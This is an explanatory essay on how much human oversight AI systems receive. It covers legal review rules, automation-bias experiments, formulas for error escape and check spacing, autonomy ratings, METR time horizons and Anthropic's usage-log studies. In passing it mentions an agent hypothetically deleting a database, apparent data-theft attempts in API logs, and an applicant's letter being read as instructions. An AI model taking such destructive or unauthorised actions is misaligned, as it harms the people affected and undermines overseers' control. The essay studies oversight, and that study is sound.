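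The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. According to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed. It told the Associated Press that it had abandoned the policies years ago and that its process now includes human reviews (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). Whether those reviews are meaningful would depend on the same details as at the hiring company, such as what reviewers see and how often they reinstate a driver.

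### Oversight and review in the AI Act

Unlike either data protection law, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting.

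These are abilities, and for most systems the Act doesn't specify how often anyone must use them. An exception is remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to verify a match before anyone acts on it. The hiring software could have a dashboard, an override button and a manual, and still reject 800 people while the recruiter is away. That might satisfy the design requirement in Article 14 but would fail the UK test of meaningful involvement. The Act separately requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Li and colleagues point out that the requirements work only if those people have the information and powers that Article 14 assumes.

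Article 14 does not yet bind the hiring company's supplier. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that EU governments approved in June postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment.

Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, gives human review a more direct legal effect. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. Publishers who want to avoid the label therefore have a reason to claim human review.

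The article doesn't specify what the review has to include. Suppose a news site generates 500 articles about local elections, and an editor with the authority to stop any of them reads each for spelling before publication. She can't detect a wrong figure unless she compares it with the official results. A report by the consultancy Deloitte for the Australian government contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, and Li and colleagues note that it came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media. A reviewer could have exposed the quotation only by checking it against the judgment, not by reading the report more carefully.

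### How well people check AI output

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. Combinations tended to gain when people alone did better than the AI, and to lose when the AI alone did better.

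This weakens the case for adding a human reviewer to software that already performs well. Li and colleagues give two reasons why a check can fail to help: people miss the AI's errors, and they sometimes turn correct outputs into wrong ones. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they are limited evidence of how people work with current models, and many tested ways of combining judgements that don't resemble a review step. They still show that a person and an AI together can perform worse than the better of the two alone.

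In an experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists failed to correct more than half of the errors.

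Hiring decisions show a similar effect. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one racial group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants took part online and had no stake in the hire, so professional recruiters might be less likely to follow biased recommendations.

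Reviewers may catch fewer errors when the software is usually good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters AI tools of differing quality to help them assess applications. Recruiters with the better AI made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one, because they put in less effort and followed its recommendations more readily. An error-catching rate that the company measured with last year's scorer could therefore be too high for this year's, if the scorer has improved.

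### 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known case of nominal review is that of the US health insurer Cigna, described in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, March 2023). Cigna's software checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor, who could sign off denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

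At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. A doctor signed every denial before it was issued, and the doctors had medical training and the authority to refuse. But they lacked time and, because they did not open the files, information. A classification based only on who approved each denial would put Cigna's process at Level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts if a person approves.

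Cigna disputed the reporting. It said the process applied to common, low-cost procedures, took place after treatment and so never denied anyone care, and used simple code-matching instead of AI. Cigna may well be right that the process didn't use AI, but that doesn't change how much a doctor reviewed.

A committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for information that May, and patients in California sued in July. A federal judge allowed part of the lawsuit to go ahead in March 2025. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional can deny care as medically unnecessary, so an insurer cannot leave such a denial to software. The law would not by itself stop an insurer from giving a doctor 1.2 seconds to decide, although the doctor must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances.

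### People behind an "automatic" product

The opposite mislabelling also happens when a company sells a product as automatic but people secretly do the work. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, studied online workers who support AI for small payments. Some prepare training data, some check outputs, and others stand in for the AI while the customer believes software is responding.

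US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud in April 2025. They allege that he told investors AI completed customers' purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere placed the orders. Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants, is a less extreme case. It disclosed in 2023 filings that remote workers helped with more than 70% of orders, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that it had misled investors about how far the product replaced human staff.

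Presto's workers may have been correcting a real system, so it would be wrong to label the whole system either autonomous or human-operated. A more useful description would give the shares of orders that software completed alone, that a person corrected, and that a person entered from scratch. Only the corrections count as human review, because when a worker enters the whole order, there is no AI output to examine. The system has no autonomy for that order.

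Hidden workers also make evidence about capability unreliable. If an insurer bought an "autonomous" claims system based on a trial in which contractors handled the hard cases, it would learn how good the software was only after the contractors left.

### How many errors escape

Coverage and reviewer quality can be combined in one formula. Let $c$ be the review coverage and $d$ the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects an error in an output she sees. If errors are spread evenly, she sees a share $c$ of them and catches a share $d$ of those. The share that escapes is

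$$1 - cd$$

With $c = 0.2$ and $d = 0.5$, the reviewer sees 20 of every 100 errors and catches 10, so 90% escape. Raising $d$ to 1 would still let 80% escape, because the reviewer never sees those errors. Raising $c$ to 1 with $d$ still at 0.5 would let 50% escape. If the reviewer caught errors at the same rate as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, between 54% and 80% would escape even with every case reviewed.

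Raising coverage $c$ can lower $d$, because the reviewer has less time for each application. Suppose the recruiter has 20 hours. She can give 200 applications six minutes each, or 1,000 applications 72 seconds each. If the shorter time cuts her chance of catching an error from 0.5 to 0.1, then $cd$ is 0.1 in both cases, and 90% of errors are missed. The company could then advertise that it reviews every application, even though it catches no more errors than when it reviewed 200.

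It also leaves out the damage a reviewer can do. Let $e$ be the software's error rate and $h$ the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct output. The error rate after review is

$$e(1 - cd) + (1 - e)ch$$

If the software is wrong 5% of the time ($e$) and the reviewer checks everything, catches half the errors ($d$) and spoils 3% of the correct outputs ($h$), the final error rate is 2.5% plus 2.85%, or 5.35%, which is slightly worse than without review. Review reduces errors only when $ed$ is greater than $(1-e)h$, so here the reviewer must spoil fewer than about 2.6% of correct outputs. If the software's error rate fell to 1%, that limit would fall to about 0.5%. This is one way to get the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found, in which humans and AI together do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better than the human.

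### When the score chooses what people see

The larger problem with $1 - cd$ is the assumption that errors are spread evenly between reviewed and unreviewed cases. In the hiring pipeline, the errors come from the same score that determines which applications the recruiter sees.

Suppose the software makes 50 errors in sorting the 1,000 applicants. It rejects 40 people who should have reached the recruiter and passes on 10 who should not have. Of these 50 people, the recruiter sees only the 10 who were passed on and, with $d = 0.5$, catches five.

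| Type of error | Errors | Share the recruiter sees | Caught | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicant rejected | 40 | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Weak applicant passed on | 10 | 100% | 5 | 50% |
| All errors | 50 | 20% | 5 | 90% |

Overall, 90% of errors escape, as the formula predicts, but that figure is wrong for each type of error. Review catches none of the errors that harm applicants, but it protects the company by catching half of the weak candidates before an interview is wasted on them. With a different mix of errors, the formula's overall figure would be wrong too. Correcting the formula requires defining $c$ as the share of *errors* that reach a reviewer, calculated separately for each type of error.

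Letting software choose the cases can also help reviewers catch more errors. If it sends them the 20% of applications with the most uncertain scores, these contain 80% of the errors, and reviewers catch half of those errors, then the share missed falls to $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5$, or 60%. This requires a measure of the software's uncertainty, whereas the hiring company selects applications by suitability. Even with such a measure, the scorer may show no uncertainty about the applicant whose dates the parser misread.

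The company can't know how many of the 800 rejections are errors unless somebody checks. It could have the recruiter read 50 of the rejected applications, chosen at random, without seeing the scores. If she thought three deserved to go through, this would suggest about 48 wrongly rejected applicants in total, although with such a small sample anything from about 16 to 130 would be plausible. If she overlooked some strong applicants, the true figure would be higher.

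Li and colleagues recommend sampled audits of this kind for work such as classification and preliminary risk screening. Under the ICO's draft, they do not count as meaningful involvement. Both positions are reasonable. An audit estimates how often the scorer is wrong and lets the company fix it, but the law protects individual applicants, and the audit does not help the 750 whom nobody sampled. The company could do the audit and still have to treat all 800 rejections as solely automated.

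### How far apart checks can be

Li and colleagues model how many steps an AI agent should take on a long task before somebody checks its work. They divide the task into units, such as one cycle in which a coding agent edits a program, tests it and tries again. Each unit is correct with probability at least $p$, provided that all the earlier ones were, so the chance that $L$ units in a row are all correct is at least $p^L$.

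The designer chooses a target $\tau$, the lowest acceptable chance of reaching the next check without an error. Requiring $p^L \ge \tau$ and taking logarithms gives the longest permissible gap:

$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the ratio is 13.5, so $L^*$ is 13. The probability that all 13 units succeed is 0.513. With 14 units, it would fall to 0.488, which is below the target.

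| Chance each unit is correct ($p$) | Target ($\tau$) | Longest gap between checks ($L^*$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 13 units |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 2 units |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 68 units |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 10 units |

The figure of 13 is an illustration and would make a poor rule of thumb. A target of 0.5 accepts that nearly half of the segments could contain an error when they reach the checker. Raising the target to 0.9 cuts the gap between checks to two units. The answer also depends on what counts as a unit, and someone has to measure $p$ for the particular system and task. The calculation doesn't require independent units, but it assumes that $p$ stays constant, and Li and colleagues cite experiments in which some AI models made more mistakes after earlier ones. Each segment must also start from a correct state, so an error missed at one check undermines the guarantee for the next segment.

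The formula for $L^*$ does not account for how good the checker is. Li and colleagues handle that separately with $q$, the probability that a check corrects an error that reaches it (the same quantity as $d$ above). They assume that checks never spoil correct work. A task of 100 units with a check every 13 has eight checks. If each corrects 99% of the errors that reach it, the chance that any of the eight leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%. If each corrects only half, that upper limit rises to 89%, which is too high to give much assurance.

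More frequent checks would not improve this guarantee. With the same mediocre checker, checking after every two units gives a limit of about 92%, because the calculation counts every missed error as a failure, even if a later check would have caught it. For the same reason, a single check at the end of the 100 units has a lower limit than eight checks (1.0% with the 99% checker). Li and colleagues warn that these limits can't show which schedule is better. A final check might also come too late, since the agent could already have deleted a database at unit 40.

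They therefore add a separate rule that requires a check before any serious irreversible action, whatever $L^*$ allows. The hiring pipeline shows why this rule is necessary. Parsing, scoring and sorting are only three units, fewer than the 13 allowed when $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.5$, so the formula would permit all three to run without a check. But the probability that all three succeed is only 0.857, and the pipeline runs once for each of 1,000 applicants. As many as 143 applicants could have an error in their file when the software decides whether to send the rejection email.

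## Testing autonomy before deployment

Before a company lets screening software reject anyone, it would like to know how much human involvement to expect. Someone can read the code to see where the software stops for a person, or run the software on test cases and record how much help it needs. The company might also look up the underlying model's *time horizon*, a widely quoted measure of the length of tasks an AI can complete. The time horizon measures capability, and so, in part, do the test runs.

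### Reading the code

An AI agent combines a language model with ordinary software that passes information to the model, gives it tools and determines when to ask a person. Cihon and colleagues call this software the orchestration code, and propose rating an agent's autonomy by reading the code without running the agent. In their pilot on ten AutoGen applications, three researchers scored each application on five attributes and agreed on a result. Two of the attributes, actions and environment, describe the impact a system could have, and the other three describe oversight. The table paraphrases the levels and gives the number of applications at each.

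| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only (0) | Tools set up for specific actions (2) | Can run any code (8) |
| Environment | Sealed off from the host computer, with limits on internet access, memory or computing power (1) | Sealed off, without those limits (2) | Direct access to the host computer and the internet (7) |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order (2) | Flexible order, with a limit on the number of exchanges (5) | No limit (3) |
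| Human in the loop | Always consults the user (2) | Consults the user about when to stop, or varies between agents (1) | Never consults the user (7) |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) |

Most levels correspond to particular settings. AutoGen's setting for human input has three values, "always", "terminate" and "never", which match the three levels in the human-in-the-loop row. A missing setting can also raise the rating. If the developer sets no maximum number of exchanges between agents, the application gets the highest level for orchestration.

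Developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, so the people who write a framework can affect oversight in applications they have never seen. One exception was Composio, whose developers consistently overrode the default that isolates an agent's code from the host computer.

The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.64. Agreement was highest for orchestration (0.67) and human in the loop (0.65), lower for observability (0.47) and lowest for actions (0.30). Actions were hard to rate because developers can add tools that AutoGen's own settings don't mention. For observability, the raters had trouble separating logs that help a developer from information that helps a user. The published observability results are also inconsistent, since the results table puts five applications at the lower level but Cihon and colleagues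 write that none scored there.

Code inspection is cheap, and it cannot cause harm because the system doesn't run. Cihon and colleagues suggest using AI graders to extend it to all open-source AutoGen applications. In a hiring pipeline, however, inspection can show that the software waits for a recruiter to click, but not whether she reads the application first. Cihon and colleagues also exclude users' needs and competence from the method.

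An agent's setting for human input can be misleading. An agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, but it may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is the difference between Level 5, where the computer needs approval, and Level 6, where it goes ahead unless someone objects. The frequency of approval is also hard to interpret. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on which actions require approval.

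An inspector also can't calculate review coverage from the code, because the code doesn't show how many cases take each route. The hiring software has a cut-off score, but the number of applicants below it depends on who applies. The same program might reject 800 of 1,000 applicants one month and 300 of 1,000 the next.

### Adding help until the agent passes

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but object that it misses how an agent and its user interact. They propose an *assisted evaluation*, in which the agent attempts test tasks with a person or another AI standing by as the user.

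1. The agent works alone. If it reaches a success threshold, T, on all the main tasks, it is at L5, the level at which the user only observes.
2. If it falls short, the user approves or refuses its actions in the next round, as at L4.
3. If it still falls short, the user also gives advice (L3), then shares the work (L2), and finally directs it (L1).
4. The user keeps a record of every contribution. Once the agent reaches T, evaluators use the record to assign its level.

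An L1 agent would need all five rounds, so evaluators can save money by starting at the level they expect and then adding or removing help.

Suppose the hiring company is considering an agent that decides whether to reject an application or pass it on. It tests the agent on 100 old applications for which experienced recruiters have agreed on the right answer, and sets T at 90%. The pass rates below are invented.

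| Help from the recruiter | Level if the agent passes | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | L5 | 78% | 93% |
| Approves or refuses each proposed rejection | L4 | 84% | Not needed |
| Also answers questions about unclear cases | L3 | 91% | Not needed |
| Also takes over some of the applications | L2 | 96% | Not needed |

With the older model, the agent first passes when the recruiter answers its questions, so it is at L3. This result depends heavily on the threshold T. The same agent would have been at L5 with a threshold of 75% and at L2 with one of 95%.

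A more basic problem is that the least help an agent needs to succeed largely measures its capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. Yet switching to the newer model moves this agent from L3 to L5, although nobody has changed when it is designed to consult the recruiter.

A product's design affects the result if evaluators leave its controls switched on. If the software can't send a rejection without the recruiter's click, it will fail the round run without a user, however good its model is, and the newer version will be rated L4. If evaluators switch off the approval step for the test, the same version will be rated L5. An assisted evaluation therefore measures the help the model needs together with the help the design requires, and a single level can't show which determined the result.

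This matters most for bad software that runs unsupervised. Suppose the company's existing scorer is a crude keyword counter that can't reach 90% without a recruiter working alongside it. The test would put it at L2, which suggests that it works closely with people. But the company can still let it reject 800 people unsupervised, which makes it L5 by Feng, McDonald and Zhang's own definition.

The method makes more sense for the proposed certificates, which would cap an agent's level of autonomy. A government agency, nonprofit or company would issue each certificate, and the developer would have to renew it after changing the agent's tools or setting. It is reasonable to base that cap on the least help the agent needs. If the screening agent reaches 90% only when it can ask questions, the company shouldn't run it with approvals alone.

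The developer also has to show that the agent behaves at the certified level of autonomy and no higher. An agent that fails a task without help may still attempt it alone, so the certifier would have to check separately that it stops and asks for help.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang offer the procedure as a sketch and report no trial of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured something similar in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants to work with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. If that result were the threshold, switching models would have cut the human work needed to reach it by 45%. The pilot covered only one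 task, but it illustrates how changing only the model can reduce the human help needed.

### Time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the *50% time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take human experts. METR predicts that an agent with a two-hour time horizon will succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours.

To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success. One way to write the curve is

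$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human expert takes, $h$ is the agent's time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half. If $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The best models now have time horizons too long to measure precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model was close to the limit of what the test could measure. Cotra also treats the estimate as noisy because the test had few very long tasks and METR more often had to guess how long those take humans. METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with that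 set of tasks.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

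The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the length of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But if METR's figures for how long tasks take humans were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

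The same proportional increase in time horizon can also be harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The hours in a 12-hour horizon describe how difficult a task is for a person. METR says they do not mean that an agent can run for 12 hours without supervision, though they are easily read that way. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

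Time horizons also can't measure supervision because every agent works on the test tasks without human help. Any difference between two horizons therefore has to come from what the models can do. A company that deploys a model can require approval for every step, however long the model's horizon.

Some researchers nevertheless treat task length as a scale of autonomy. Cihon and colleagues, for example, list METR's task lengths, from a few minutes to a month, as autonomy levels alongside SAE's levels for cars. This would be reasonable if autonomy meant an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which is the definition Lassiter and Bent use. Completing long tasks is good evidence of that capacity, but it doesn't show whether anyone is guiding the agent in practice.

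A long horizon is also weak evidence that a model would be good at hiring. The tasks behind the Opus 4.6 estimate came mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer could check the answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models in the November update to design new AI evaluations, which takes more judgement. Its staff found none of the designs useful. Choosing whom to interview also takes judgement, and the company may not learn for months whether it chose well.

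### Several agents and several people

Code inspection can show which agents in a pipeline consult a person, as long as the inspector reports each agent separately. Cihon and colleagues' pilot instead gave each application a single rating, and two applications with similar arrangements received opposite ratings. In both Dream Team and GraphRAG, only one sub-agent consulted a person. The scoring rules put such a mixture at the middle level, but the results table lists Dream Team as never consulting the user and GraphRAG as always consulting the user.

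The inspector also needs the code for the whole pipeline. If the hiring company buys its parser, scorer and email program from three suppliers, each supplier's code shows only part of how an application is handled. At the recruiter's stage, the only code to inspect is the code for the screen she works on.

Assisted evaluation can give every agent a high level and still miss a weakness in the pipeline. Suppose three agents handle each application in turn, and each is right 93% of the time when working alone. With T at 90%, all three are at L5. If their errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the pipeline is right only $0.93^3$, or about 80%, of the time, which is below the 90% threshold that each agent met. A pipeline in which one agent checks another's work might instead do better than its parts, so evaluators have to test the whole pipeline.

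Testing the whole pipeline still produces a single autonomy level, which could hide the difference between the 800 applicants and the 200. The user's record could preserve that difference by listing which applications the user handled. It should also include whether the user was a person or another AI.

A time horizon is even less informative about a pipeline that handles many short cases. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide the problems between them. Likewise, if a recruiter needs five minutes to screen an application, screening 1,000 of them is still a five-minute task. Software with a five-minute horizon, which by METR's measure would get about half of five-minute tasks wrong, could reject 800 people in a morning with nobody watching.

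## Measuring autonomy from records of use

Once people are using a system, its logs can show how long it ran before stopping, how often someone interrupted it and which steps went ahead without approval. These depend on what users do, so tests before deployment can't measure them. But logs cover only the part of a pipeline visible to whoever keeps them. If the hiring company's summariser runs on an AI provider's model, the provider has a record of all 200 summaries but not of the recruiter reading them.

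### How long an agent runs before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses records from two sources. The first is Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The second is its public API, through which other companies' software calls the Claude models. The API covers many more kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably link one request to the next, so it analysed each action separately.

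For Claude Code, the study measured the length of each *turn*, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests two reasons for the fall: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

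Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain the rise in turn length, because it was smooth across model releases. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. The smoothness is reasonable evidence that users' habits and the product's design matter too. Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is a loose measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and so does an agent that splits the work among subagents. Turn length also doesn't show whether anyone was watching, since someone who follows every step on screen for 45 minutes without typing produces the same turn length as someone who leaves.

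Anthropic also counted how often its own staff intervened. Between August and December 2025, the average fell from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged which tasks were hardest and which had succeeded. Like INSYTE's score for independence from intervention, this count leaves out people who watch without stepping in.

### Approving less and interrupting more

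By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to approving everything automatically. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

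Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves each step can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and interrupts when something goes wrong. In the OECD's terms, the user moves from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

That is plausible, but other factors could produce the same pattern. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushes beginners towards manual approval. The figures cover only people who signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user and may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start.

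An interruption isn't always a correction either. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason:

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| They had changed what they wanted | 5% |

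If experienced users interrupted for the same mix of reasons, they supplied context or corrections in about 3% of turns (32% of 9%). The logs can't show how many of the other turns someone was watching closely enough to catch a mistake.

Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), while only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Someone reading an agent's code before deployment could easily miss these pauses, because the model determines when they happen. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

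Anthropic argues from these patterns that regulators should look at whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, rather than require a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The data support the claim that experienced users move away from step-by-step approval, but the study doesn't compare how many errors the two styles of supervision catch. The argument also suits coding better than hiring, because a programmer can usually run the code again after a mistake, while a mistaken rejection has already reached the applicant.

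### A million tool calls

A *tool call* is a single use of a tool by an AI model, such as reading a file, running a program or sending a message. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API and used Claude to classify each one from the surrounding instructions and conversation. An estimated 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. An estimated 73% had a human in the loop "in some way", and an estimated 0.8% were irreversible.

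When Anthropic's researchers checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper bound. Many transcripts contain text written by a person who isn't directing the agent. For example, a program that moderates online comments sends Claude a series of messages written by people. The hiring company's scorer would likewise send it 1,000 cover letters, and an applicant's letter might be mistaken for a person's instructions.

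Correcting this error would lower the 73%. But people may review more of the output than the records show, because Anthropic can't see what its customers do with it. A call that produces an applicant summary may appear to involve nobody, even though the recruiter reads the summary an hour later. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on the human involvement visible around each call, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of final outputs that people review.

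The share of irreversible actions depends on the unit counted. Suppose an agent makes 125 tool calls for each application, and only the last, which sends a rejection email, is irreversible. Then 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, the same share as in Anthropic's sample, but every application ends in an irreversible action. Anthropic warns that sampling by tool call gives extra weight to agents that make many calls. Anthropic also can't always tell whether an action was real. A financial trade might be part of a simulation, and Anthropic believes that many apparent attempts to steal data were safety tests.

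Human involvement was less common in more complex tasks. Claude detected it in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. The levels had no fixed criteria, so the scores are useful for comparing actions but mean little by themselves. The autonomy scores measure how independently an agent appears to operate, not whether somebody checks the result.

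All the calls went to one company's models, and nearly half were for software engineering. Patterns of use also differ greatly between that company's products. In its Economic Index report of January 2026, Anthropic found that people were learning, refining their work or getting feedback in just over half of conversations with the Claude chatbot, while automated use dominated in the API. By June, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use AI.

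### Who makes the decisions

Turn lengths and approvals don't show who chose what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to measure this in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) listed the meaningful decisions in each session. It separated planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) from execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and attributed each decision to the user or to Claude.

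On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Combining the two figures would lose most of this information, because the result depends on how many decisions of each kind a session contains. At these rates, the user would make 30% of all decisions in a session with five planning decisions and 20 execution decisions, but 60% in a session with 20 planning decisions and five execution decisions. A share of decisions also counts each decision equally, however much depends on it.

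The report also counted how many actions Claude took after each message from the user. The average was around 10, and some messages led to more than 100. Claude took about eight actions per message when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

Users' knowledge of the task made a similar difference. A message from a novice typically set off about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. The gap remained after Anthropic accounted for the kind of work, the value of the task, the user's occupation and the family of model. The same product can therefore run with very different autonomy for two customers. But part of this gap may come from the method. Claude rated expertise from the transcript, partly by how precisely users gave directions, and precise directions may themselves let an agent do more before it needs further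 input.

The report leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. The 70% and 20% therefore describe only sessions in which a person took part, and exclude cases such as a scheduled program that runs Claude Code overnight with nobody giving it instructions as it works.

### How much AI research does AI lead?

AI companies have begun to publish similar figures about their own research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs report how much of their research and development is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) put the verb in quotation marks in *Anthropic says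 Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and the meaning of "led" depends on a particular scale.

The scale comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, the "AI-led" level, AI completes most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, Anthropic produced its estimate in four steps:

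1. It drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from a sample of work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026.
2. It organised them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part.
4. A separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

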